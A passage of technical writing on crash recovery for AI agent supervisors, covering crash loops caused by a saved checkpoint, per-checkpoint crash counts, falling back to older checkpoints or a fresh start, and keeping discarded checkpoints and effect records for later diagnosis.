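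The most awkward case is a saved state that caused the crash. The conversation may contain a tool result so large that the harness runs out of memory while loading it, or a restored process may fail at the same instruction each time. The supervisor then restores the checkpoint, the agent crashes, and the cycle repeats. Recovery systems offer little protection against this. The nearest safeguard is in Zhang and Liu's software, which allows three recovery attempts and keeps its count of past work outside the restored state, so that restoring a checkpoint does not erase the count.

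A supervisor could extend this by counting crashes for each checkpoint as well as for each agent. If the agent crashes twice within minutes of being restored from the same checkpoint, the supervisor tries an older one. If the older checkpoint works, the fault is probably in something saved between the two. If the agent crashes at the same step from both checkpoints, the cause is more likely the code, the machine or the task, and further restores are pointless. Before parking the agent, the supervisor can try one fresh start with an empty conversation, the last commit that passed its tests and a handover note built from the log.

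Discarding a checkpoint should mean marking it as unusable rather than deleting it, because someone may need it to find out what went wrong. The record of effects also has to be kept and used, because an agent that starts again from nothing still has an unconfirmed order with the rental company.
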